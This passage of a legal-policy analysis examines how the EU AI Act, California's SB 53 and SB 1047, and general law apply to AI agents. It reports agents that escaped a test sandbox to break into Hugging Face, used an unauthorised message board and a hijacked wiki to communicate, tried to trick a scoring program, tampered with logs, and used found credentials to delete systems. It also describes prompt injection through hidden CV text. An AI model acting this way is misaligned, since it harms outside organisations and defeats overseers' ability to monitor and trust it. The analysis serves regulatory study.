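Whether the Act deals adequately with security is harder to judge. An applicant could hide a line of white text in a CV telling the assistant to rank them first. Attackers have already used hidden instructions on a website to make Google's Antigravity agent steal a user's login details. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, object that the Act lists familiar attacks that do not reflect this threat. But the Act also has a general requirement that high-risk systems resist outsiders who exploit their weaknesses, and its list includes inputs designed to make a model err. The white text seems to fit both descriptions, so the provider's difficulty would be building a reliable defence. The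 objection is stronger for attacks that combine many individually harmless actions into a harmful plan.

The assistant could also misuse personal data. While checking an internal applicant's experience, it might find an old email about their medical treatment and let that affect the score. The AI Act leaves privacy mainly to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits the use of personal data to purposes compatible with the one it was collected for. Employers must also assess high-risk uses of personal data in advance. That works best if they know which data the system will use, but an agent may select data as it works. The employer could avoid much of this problem by giving the assistant access only to a recruitment folder, though that would make the assistant less convenient.

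The Act's fairness rules have a clear gap. Public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance must assess a high-risk system's effects on people's fundamental rights before they start using it. Private employers that use AI to rank job applicants are exempt, even though the risk was well known. Amazon had abandoned a recruitment tool after finding that it marked down CVs that mentioned women's activities. The exemption also covers ordinary recruitment software, so a capability shift did not cause it. Applicants still have some protection, because providers must examine their data for bias and rejected applicants can ask the employer to explain the system's role in the decision.

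Two other gaps are more specific to agents. Companies that supply the tools an agent uses, such as a search service for professional profiles, are usually neither model providers nor system providers, so the Act relies mostly on contracts to make them share information. The Act also barely addresses harm that arises from interactions between systems. *Regulating AI Agents* cites research on German petrol stations, where pricing algorithms colluded to raise margins at drivers' expense. A provider that tests only its own product could easily miss such an effect.

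### What the Code of Practice adds

The rules for general-purpose models do not depend on intended purpose, so they are easier to apply to agents. The main guidance on them is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Twenty-four model providers have signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta has refused.

The Code is voluntary, and sources disagree about its legal effect. *Regulating AI Agents* states that following the Code creates a presumption of compliance with the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, says that only formal European standards can create this presumption. The Commission has not yet requested any such standards for models.

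The Code's safety chapter requires developers of models with systemic risk to always assess four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. Developers must also consider a model's autonomy, tool use, ability to evade human oversight and potential to collude with other AI systems. They must test it with the kinds of tools and software that turn a model into an agent. A developer might give it a long job, such as handling customers' requests, then change the conditions partway through and watch for unwanted actions. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and assess it again.

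This is much closer to how agents work than the accuracy rules are. The Code is vaguer about remedies. It lists measures such as ways to identify agents and monitor incidents, but developers decide which are suitable, and it does not discuss emergency stops for agents. Some of its more familiar safeguards, such as filters that block harmful requests, are also less useful when harm comes from a long series of ordinary actions.

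The Code adds little protection for the 400 job applicants. Discrimination is not among the four dangers that developers must always assess. It counts as a systemic risk only if it arises from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could have large-scale effects. An assistant built on an older model could discriminate against women at thousands of companies, and the Code would not apply.

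### Who would enforce the rules

Under the 2026 amendment, the AI Office supervises a system as well as its model if the same company developed both. If OpenAI built the office assistant, the AI Office would supervise both. If a smaller firm built the same product on OpenAI's model, a national authority would supervise the assistant while the AI Office supervised the model.

Providers normally classify their own systems by risk, and most systems need no official approval before sale. In a 2023 study, experts could not clearly classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. Providers must report a serious incident once they can establish a causal link to their system, but that link may be hard to establish when the system is an agent. For example, if a hiring assistant rejected every applicant from one university, the fault might lie in the model, the seller's software, a search tool or the employer's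 instructions, and the evidence would be split among four companies.

The authorities are also short of people. The AI Office had 125 employees across six units in late 2025. Its evaluation unit had 36 when the office's powers over model providers were about to begin, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The experts who led the drafting of the Code had proposed 100 for the safety unit alone. Recruitment is difficult because the AI Office pays senior technical staff at most about $109,000, while Britain's AI Security Institute pays up to $175,000. Brando Benifei, Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, believes the office has the legal powers it needs but wants the Commission to give it more resources, expertise and political support, as Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. A lack of staff would weaken any law,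 even one written specifically for agents.

### The delay to December 2027

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment published on 24 July 2026, postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 for recruitment and the other listed uses, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

These duties were postponed because the technical standards that explain how to comply were late, as were the national authorities, and not because of agents. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. The Commission had wanted to tie the start of the duties to the standards. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, as the law firm Paul Weiss explains, so the duties will begin even if the standards are unfinished.

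Because of the delay, neither the Commission nor its critics can yet prove their case on high-risk systems. No company has had to show how a person can oversee an agent under the Act, so there is no example of the rules working or of a compliant agent that still did harm. The critics rely mainly on a close reading of the text, which is good evidence of what the Act requires but weaker evidence of how companies and regulators will apply it. They also cite real failures, such as a 13-hour outage in December 2025 that Amazon's coding agent Kiro caused by deleting a live system. Such incidents show that agents can do serious damage, but not that the high-risk rules would have failed to prevent it, since those rules were not in force and might not have covered a coding tool.

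The model rules will provide evidence sooner. The Commission has sent providers its first formal requests for information, asking how they secure their models, allow outside testing and monitor models after release. The answers could show whether providers are testing their models as agents the way the Code describes.

The standards bodies can also use the extra time. Gardhouse and Oueslati want them to settle how people can oversee an agent, how to manage the data it collects continuously, and what accuracy means for a task with no single right answer.

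Until December 2027, an employer can let the assistant rank job applicants without meeting any of the high-risk duties. This leaves applicants with less protection, although data protection and discrimination law still apply. Some systems may be exempt for longer, because a system already on the market before a cut-off date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. The European Commission's draft gives that date as 2 August 2026. Authorities will have to decide whether giving an old assistant a new model or another tool counts as a significant change.

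## Unreleased models that acted on outside systems, summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI models that companies were testing in-house broke into other organisations' computers. The AI Act's high-risk duties were still more than a year from taking effect. Most of the Act's duties for models depend on a provider placing a model on the market, and the model responsible for most of the worst incident had never been released, so lawyers disagreed about whether those duties applied. California's SB 53 covers a developer's internal use of its models, but state officials concluded that it did not require a report.

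### What the models did

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems, and five days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had been testing several models' hacking ability on 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Agents working on the test got out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and looked for answers on other companies' systems. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers and took login credentials, some private data and four private collections of code.

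OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. In late May one of its teams saw agents passing messages to each other and using the internet against the rules. On 27 June staff responding to a security alert traced unusual activity to the hacking test, but advised that the test could continue. OpenAI did not link its models to the intrusion until 20 July.

Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and only a few employees used. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial OpenAI model, was also involved. OpenAI ran both with reduced safeguards to measure what the models could do without them.

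Three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). According to Greenblatt's summary, about 1,200 agents, each meant to work alone, used an unauthorised shared message board. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that 700 agents joined the attack. It also reports that the researchers agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well the company's safeguards or its own investigation had worked, so the public has better evidence about the agents' behaviour than about the company's.

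Two earlier incidents came to light in September. In the spring, OpenAI agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki and written about 18,000 posts there over two months to exchange messages. Outside researchers found the posts, and OpenAI confirmed its role on 5 September. Other researchers reported that in May OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the rest of the report.

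Other developers had similar accidents. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Google announced on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, partly by guessing login details. Meta also disclosed that its agents had gained unauthorised access to outside systems.

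### The AI Act's exemption for testing

Under Article 2(8), the AI Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Under Article 55(1)(c), a provider whose model has systemic risk must tell the AI Office about any serious incident "without undue delay".

Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* concludes that the intrusion probably fell outside this duty because the main model was unreleased and the test was internal. Huxiu's Chinese legal commentary *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) finds the same gap in the Act's definitions, which exclude models used only for research before release and make a company a provider only once it places a model on the market.

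Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but OpenAI's test probably did not become a real-world test when the agents escaped and reached Hugging Face's live servers. The Act defines real-world testing as something a company does on purpose, to gather data about how a system performs outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had tried to keep its test inside the laboratory. Lawmakers wrote the exception for real-world testing to regulate planned trials.

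The exemption rests on the assumption that a model can affect outsiders only once its developer supplies it to someone. This was roughly true in 2023, when a model in a laboratory mostly produced text for the researchers testing it. But an agent with strong hacking skills can do damage during testing. Küsters points out that developers run their most demanding tests before release, so the exemption covers the period when they deliberately remove safeguards and ask a model to do dangerous things. Lawmakers could have learned from aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as on flights in regular service.

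### When internal use counts as release

A model used only in-house can still fall under the Act. Apollo Research, which studies deception and loss of control in AI systems, reads the exemption in Article 2(8) as covering only the time before any deployment, internal or external. On that reading, a company loses the exemption when it starts using a finished model for its own work. Apollo Research notes that this is less certain for general-purpose models, because the relevant part of the Act mentions only placing them on the market.

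The Commission's guidelines partly fill that gap. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, they treat internal use of a model as placing it on the market if the model is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if its use affects the rights of people in the EU. *Are You a GPAI Model Provider?*, by the law firm Weil, gives two examples. An in-house model counts as being on the market if a financial company's staff use it to recommend investments to clients, even though no client uses it directly, but not if staff use it to draft internal reports.

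OpenAI's research model seems closer to the second example. A small number of employees used it for research, and OpenAI's accounts do not suggest that any product depended on it. The answer might be different if engineers had used the model to write ChatGPT's code. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act.

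The part of the guidelines about people's rights is harder to apply. The private data that the agents took might have included information about Europeans, in which case the model affected their rights. But the test in the guidelines is how a company uses its model, and OpenAI was not using this one to process anybody's data. If an accident could bring a model within the Act, a developer would learn only after the accident whether it had a duty to prevent it.

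### Duties over a model's whole life

The Commission takes a broader view of the Act. It told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model". In its view, that lifecycle begins with the main training run and ends when the developer retires the model. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) had described the same view a year before the summer's incidents.

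Article 55 gives the Commission some support. It requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use, which suggests that what happens during development can matter.

The two articles are easiest to reconcile for a model that eventually goes on sale. Suppose a developer starts training a model in January, the model breaks into another company's systems in May, and the developer releases it in September. The Commission could examine how the developer had managed the risks since January. But if the developer cancelled the release in August, the Act might never apply to the model. So in May, when a report would be most useful, nobody could be sure whether the developer had to file one.

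The Commission's statement does not clearly resolve this for a model that its developer never meant to sell. Article 2(8) limits the scope of the whole Act, so a court may be reluctant to let Article 55 override it. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that experts have not agreed on how the AI Office can use its powers over a model that its developer is still testing. If the exemption covers models never meant for sale, developers have some reason to keep their most dangerous models in-house, though nothing suggests that OpenAI kept its research model unreleased for that reason.

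### A model that was already on sale

GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement makes the Hugging Face case easier to decide. Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market, so it would not cover a test of a model that customers in the EU could already use.

OpenAI's technical report distinguishes the agents in the test from the commercial version of GPT-5.6 because they ran without its filters and other safeguards. This difference probably doesn't make the tested version a new model in law, because the filters are separate from the model. The Act also requires providers to test models for systemic risk, which sometimes means switching such filters off.

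GPT-5.6 Sol played a much smaller part than the research model, but one agent using it ran code on a Hugging Face server and obtained temporary credentials, and another copied a few rows from a private dataset into a public one. It is unclear whether these actions alone were serious enough to report. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, which DLA Piper (2025) lists as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Copying a few rows of test data would hardly qualify. But the agents shared tools and credentials on their message board, so it would be artificial to judge GPT-5.6 Sol's actions separately from the rest of the intrusion.

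*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. If OpenAI had tested only its research model that week, and not GPT-5.6 Sol, Hugging Face could have suffered almost the same damage, but the argument for a duty to report would have been much weaker.

### Which incidents OpenAI reported

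OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office, but news outlets disagree about whether it also reported the wiki incident. In early September, The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, citing Reuters, said that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier had confirmed a filing but would not give its date. On 18 September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. Both articles seem to stem from the same Commission warning that incident reports are "not just a tick-box", so one outlet may have misunderstood which incident the report was about.

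The Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report about RubyGems. Soares says the Act required one, but Euractiv notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. If the tasks were harmless, as OpenAI says, it probably had no duty to report. The case for a duty is stronger if the agents tried to exploit a security flaw, though the Act's definition still depends on the harm that resulted.

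The wiki even more clearly fails to meet the Act's definition. Nobody has shown that the posts caused measurable harm, and OpenAI treated the episode as misalignment (behaviour that the developer did not intend) rather than a security breach. The Code of Practice gives companies five days to report cybersecurity breaches and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. As The Next Web observed, a wiki full of agents' messages does not fit neatly into either category. OpenAI acknowledged that the AI community does "not yet have a clear standard for how to report misalignment", Euronews (2026) reported.

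If The Next Web is right about the wiki, OpenAI reported more than the definition seems to require. If Euractiv is right, OpenAI reported only the incident that had plainly damaged another company. The Commission's position on unreleased models would then matter less, because OpenAI could have left out the wiki and RubyGems incidents as not serious, whether or not the models involved had been released.

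A duty to report also works only if the company notices the incident and recognises its importance. Outsiders brought both the wiki and RubyGems incidents to public attention, and Hugging Face detected and stopped the July intrusion before OpenAI knew its models were responsible. Changing the Act's trigger would not by itself help a regulator learn of accidents the developer missed.

### Possible investigations

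In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the summer's incidents. The companies had already volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies that could open that month or in January, Stanciuc reports, citing Bloomberg. A spokesperson would say only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

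The Commission may not need to prove that OpenAI should have reported the incidents. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that they could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission could argue that companies with models on the market must manage the risks of developing them, and that failing to contain an unreleased model in a test environment is evidence of poor risk management for the company's released models too. Some legal experts doubt that the Act applies here, because both incidents happened during testing.

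Some of the penalties also don't work on unreleased models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but OpenAI's known incidents all took place before then. The AI Office can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the EU market. That would have no effect on OpenAI's research model, which was never on the market and which the company stopped training and using on 25 July. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that the more important question is what powers could prevent the next incident. He suggested that regulators might restrict models' internet access until a company has fixed its safety problems.

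### Why SB 53 did not require a report

California's SB 53 applies whether or not a model is sold. It requires developers of the largest models to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovery. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reporting form must include a question about whether the incident involved internal use of a model, according to CounselStack's copy of the law. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

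The legislature's consumer protection and privacy committee in the Assembly held a hearing on the Hugging Face intrusion on 10 August. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, testified that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The law's definition of a critical safety incident has four parts, which explain most of that answer:

| What counts as a critical safety incident | The Hugging Face intrusion |
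|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, such as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage | No known harm on this scale |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no known injury |
| A model's use of deception to undermine its developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable |

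The first three parts require actual harm. If an agent broke into a hospital's computers but nobody got hurt and the damage stayed below the threshold, the developer would have nothing to report under those parts. The fourth part can apply before harm occurs, but it has the exception for evaluations. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads this exception as covering the kind of test OpenAI was running.

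The exception is somewhat narrower than that. It covers evaluations designed to produce the deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. The METR and Redwood researchers found that agents had tried to trick the test's scoring program into accepting answers obtained by cheating, and to tamper with logs. The state could have argued that this deception fell outside the purpose of the test. It would also have had to show that the agents were undermining OpenAI's controls or monitoring, and that their behaviour revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Snow's conclusion is defensible because a scoring program is not obviously a control or a form of monitoring, but the evaluation exception alone does not settle the matter.

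The purpose of that exception is sensible, since developers might test for deception less often if they had to notify the state each time they found it. But like Article 2(8), it is based on the assumption that tests have no effects outside the test environment. A better version might exclude deception within that environment but not actions that affect anyone outside it.

The harm threshold is different because legislators chose it deliberately. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law is not meant to require a report each time an AI company has a cybersecurity incident. The law was also a compromise that followed the veto of SB 1047. Excluding the Hugging Face intrusion therefore does not by itself make the threshold obsolete. The threshold can still be criticized for giving the state little warning, since a developer can have many near misses before an incident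 kills somebody.

The summaries of internal risk could provide some of that warning. But they are confidential, so the public cannot tell what OpenAI told the state, and they rely on the developer's own assessments. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that none of the transparency laws passed in the United States would have covered these events.

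### Whether SB 1047 would have applied

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident because of its "multiple state pathways". The text of the bill largely supports him on reporting.

SB 1047 would have required developers to take precautions before training a covered model, including writing a safety plan and ensuring they could shut the model down completely. These requirements did not depend on whether OpenAI intended to release the research model. OpenAI describes the model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may well have exceeded the bill's thresholds for training compute and cost, but OpenAI's accounts do not establish this.

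The bill's definition of a safety incident was also broader than SB 53's. It included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, and a critical failure of the developer's controls, as long as the incident demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. The developer would have had to report to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of the incident, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. The bill allowed developers to use a risky model for reasonable evaluation, but its reporting rule had no exception for evaluations.

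OpenAI could have disputed that the intrusion increased the risk of a critical harm such as mass casualties, but that would have been awkward given that it called the intrusion an "unprecedented cyber incident" and a "warning shot". So Wiener is probably right about reporting. Legislators had also found wording that covered unreleased models by August 2024, the month the AI Act entered into force.

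It is much less certain that SB 1047 would have prevented the intrusion. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, argues that the bill's mandatory audits and other measures could have helped. Outside auditors would have checked each year whether OpenAI followed its own safety plan and might have noticed that staff were not passing warnings to the people responsible for security. The shutdown requirement would probably have made less difference, because OpenAI was able to stop the models once it decided to.

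The reporting rule might have helped if OpenAI had applied it early. Its staff traced suspicious activity to the hacking test on 27 June, two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's servers. If they had recognised this as a safety incident, the attorney general would have received a report by about 30 June, in time to ask why the test was continuing. But the same staff had advised that the test did not need to stop, so they might well have decided there was nothing to report.

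## Applying general law to agents, autumn 2026

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence, it would not have to show that OpenAI had released the research model or had used a certain amount of computation to train it. The duties to take reasonable care and not to deceive customers apply to a company's conduct whatever tools it uses. These duties do not depend on a particular business model, so a change of business model should not make them obsolete. This is the best argument against writing new rules for agents, and several regulators relied on it in the autumn of 2026.

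### Britain's regulators

On 8 October the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, announced that it had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute about recent tests of agents. Richard Nevinson, its director of technology regulation, said that "the fact AI agents act with autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance", as Heaton (2026) reports in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*

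The EU AI Act exempts most testing before release, but data protection law applies whenever an organisation handles personal data, including during a test. The ICO could therefore ask about the tests without first deciding whether anyone had placed the models on the market. But its powers are limited to personal data, and it had found nobody in breach when it made the announcement, according to Neely's *AI agents* (2026).

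The ICO also announced that ten large developers had changed how they handle personal data or promised to do so (Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). It accepts that some problems remain, such as how people can have their details removed from a model trained on them. A right to deletion works well when the data sits in a record that someone can find, but a trained model's information is spread across its weights. The ICO is discussing these legal limits with the government. It also asked the public to submit evidence on agents by 20 November to help it write guidance and a statutory code.

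On 30 October four regulators issued a joint statement on personal AI agents, which carry out tasks for consumers. They were the ICO, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and the communications regulator Ofcom, which work together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) sets out how existing law applies to these agents. The CMA had already warned that sweeping new rules might be "heavy-handed", according to Bristows' *AI agents are starting to act for consumers*.

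The four regulators followed this on 16 November with a letter to ministers setting out what they expect of companies that sell personal agents (DRCF, 2026). Loosemore (2026) reports in *Latest Agentic Score* that they wanted companies to approach them "early and openly", and complained that engagement "has not been consistently early or open". A practical weakness of general duties is that they apply from the day a product goes on sale, but regulators can explain beforehand what the duties require only if they know what the company plans to sell.

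The FCA then gave a more specific warning in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which addressed technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. A company that calls itself a technology provider may still need a licence, according to *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026). British law bans anyone from carrying out certain financial activities without authorisation, whatever they call themselves. If a software company's agent starts recommending investments to its users, the company may need the same licence as a human adviser.

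### The American position

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Congress's 1938 ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has refused to treat AI agents as independent actors. On that view, a company could not answer a complaint by blaming its agent. The ban has lasted because it depends on how a practice affects people, whatever the technology. But the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation, and a law that mainly protects consumers is poorly suited to dealing with an attack on another company's servers.

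Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House also prefers lawsuits to new rules, though experts doubt that American law covers rogue agents, and members of Congress are drafting bills. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan (2026) points out that this wording assumes a simple chain in which one company builds a system, another integrates it and a user directs it. The injured person must still prove the rest of the case, including that the defendant was careless.

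### The case for relying on common law

In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson argues from history that common law, which judges develop case by case, adapts to technology better than special statutes do. New technologies have repeatedly inspired wonder, then fear, then legislation. Dickinson's examples include the printing press, magazines, elevators, film, radio, comic books and video games. He uses the sociologist Stanley Cohen's theory of moral panic to explain why legislators so often overreact, treating a new technology much as they would a vice.

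Legislators know too little about a fast-moving industry, so they have to guess how it will develop when they write statutes for it. Large companies have the most to gain from influencing the rules, and they are better organised than the public. Changing a formal rule is then so slow that agencies leave it out of date or resort to informal guidance. The computing thresholds in AI laws fit this description fairly well, since legislators guessed at a number and nobody has revised it. A court, by contrast, waits for a real dispute and applies existing principles. Dickinson accepts that technology sometimes justifies changing the law, but thinks such changes should be rare, modest and general.

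A German court gave some support to this view in June 2026, when it held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. Google argued that users could check the answers themselves, but the court replied that the summaries were "above all an expression of Google's business activities" (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) likewise finds that AI mostly fits traditional liability law. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, Herbosch thinks the law needs targeted refinements, mainly for complex systems and those that benefit third parties.

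Dickinson's history is stronger evidence against hasty statutes than for common law. Comic books and video games did little harm, so legislators would have lost almost nothing by waiting. Elevators could kill people, and cities still inspect them. Common law did badly on the American railways, where judges left workers to bear the losses from accidents and Congress had to step in.

### The assumption of knowledge and control

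Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, studied British financial regulation, data protection and the rules for online platforms, along with the EU AI Act. They found that all of these regimes assume the regulated company can foresee the risks of its activities and control the tools it uses. Even technology-neutral law may depend on that assumption.

Agents weaken both parts of the assumption. A company sets the agent's goal, but the agent chooses the steps, and its supplier may know about faults that the company does not. The developer knows how the model tends to fail but not how customers will use it, while the customer knows the use but not the faults. So nobody has full knowledge and full control at the same time. (Microsoft funded the research, though its conclusions would put more duties on suppliers such as Microsoft.)

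The effect depends on whether the law requires a result or only care. Data protection law requires results, and companies that failed to achieve them have had little success blaming software. The Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants from minority groups as suspected fraudsters. It argued that no person had decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection authority disagreed. The tax authority was responsible for its decision to use the system.

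Duties to achieve results are less strict in practice than they appear. Regulators tend to be lenient with companies that followed official guidance, and they find it hard to justify a severe penalty for an isolated failure when no precautions could have removed the risk entirely. Reed and colleagues conclude that companies in effect face a standard of "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but much less strict than a guarantee.

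The paper also describes a perverse incentive. A company that monitors its agent closely produces evidence that it knew about a problem, while one that barely monitors it can plausibly claim ignorance. A regulator could reduce this incentive by treating failure to monitor as a breach, but it would then have to explain what adequate monitoring involves. In July 2026, the ICO's AI guidance still covered only systems from before generative AI.

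Some of the existing law that British regulators rely on is not general. The Online Safety Act covers services on which one user can encounter content created or shared by another. When users of Grok, an AI model, made illegal images, Ofcom could investigate how the social network X had handled the risk of their spread, but its powers did not cover the standalone Grok service's creation of images. The Act is based on the assumption that harmful content passes from one user to another through a platform, which is the kind of embedded business model that Reed described in 2007.

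General duties are most reliable when an activity or a result triggers them, as with the ban on unlicensed financial services or the duty to handle personal data fairly. The ICO found in early work on agents that even data protection depends on design choices, such as which data and tools an agent can use. A company that gives an agent a very broad purpose will find it hard to show that the agent used only the data it needed. But the company can narrow the agent's access before switching it on, so this part of the duty remains workable. Duties of care are less reliable because what they require depends on what a company could have foreseen.

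### A small firm and a stranger's system

Suppose a bookkeeping firm with six employees buys an agent from a software vendor, which built it on a large developer's model. A bookkeeper tells the agent to collect a client's missing invoices. One supplier, a food wholesaler, keeps its invoices on a website, and the client's login no longer works. The agent searches the firm's mailbox and finds an administrator's password that the wholesaler once sent to the client by mistake. It logs in, tries to repair a damaged file and deletes three weeks of orders. The wholesaler loses $200,000. It has no contract with the bookkeeping firm, the vendor or the developer.

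Something similar happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, though the damage was limited to the company's own system. According to Brinsa, a coding agent ran into a login problem, found a credential in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's main database.

The wholesaler would probably sue for negligence. It would have to prove that the defendant owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and by doing so caused a reasonably foreseeable kind of loss. Foreseeability also affects what counts as reasonable care, because people only have to guard against risks that a sensible person would anticipate. Some legal scholars argue that many AI errors will not count as foreseeable because nobody can predict what a system will do. In Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, the legal scholar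 Anat Lior says the basic idea of liability is disrupted if people cannot foresee what will go wrong with AI. The article describes a situation in which "nothing is foreseeable, and at the same time everything is foreseeable".

Liability can depend on how precisely a court describes the risk. In a 1963 British case, workmen had left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, and it exploded and burned him. The House of Lords held the employer liable even though the explosion was unexpected, because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children could reach them. Similarly, nobody at the bookkeeping firm could have predicted that its agent would delete a wholesaler's orders. But after PocketOS and the summer's attacks, a careful firm should expect that an agent might misuse a password it can access.

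A firm also has to take only those precautions that are worth their cost. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this in 1947 as a comparison. A person is careless if the burden of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

A separate mailbox for the agent, containing only invoices, might cost the firm $100. With a potential loss of $200,000, that is worthwhile if the yearly chance of such an accident is more than 1 in 2,000. Paying someone $20,000 a year to check every step would be worthwhile only if the chance were more than 1 in 10. Nobody has reliable figures for that chance, so a court would struggle to decide whether the firm needed to pay for the checks, but could much more easily justify requiring the mailbox. Negligence law can therefore still apply to unpredictable agents, but their unpredictability makes it hard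 to require costly safeguards.

The wholesaler would still be worse off than if an employee had used the password. Employers are generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer took every reasonable precaution. This common law rule also assumes a business model, in which companies act through people. Software has no legal personality, so it cannot commit a wrong for which the firm would be liable in this way. The wholesaler must instead prove that the firm itself was careless.

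Reed and colleagues suggest judging an AI system by whether it did at least as well as a person would have in the same situation. Britain already uses a similar standard for self-driving cars, which must be as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The test would be easy to apply here, because a competent bookkeeper would not log in as someone else's administrator. It would help less with tasks that no person could do at the same speed or scale.

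Two other obstacles have little to do with AI. English and American courts usually refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, and they have disagreed about whether deleting data counts as damage to property. The hacking laws would probably not help, because they apply only to someone who intentionally enters a system without permission, and the bookkeeper intended only to collect invoices.

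### The vendor and the model developer

The bookkeeping firm may be unable to pay $200,000, so the wholesaler would look further up the supply chain.

| Possible defendant | What it could have done | Main difficulty for the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping firm | Kept the agent out of the full mailbox | The firm may have little money or insurance |
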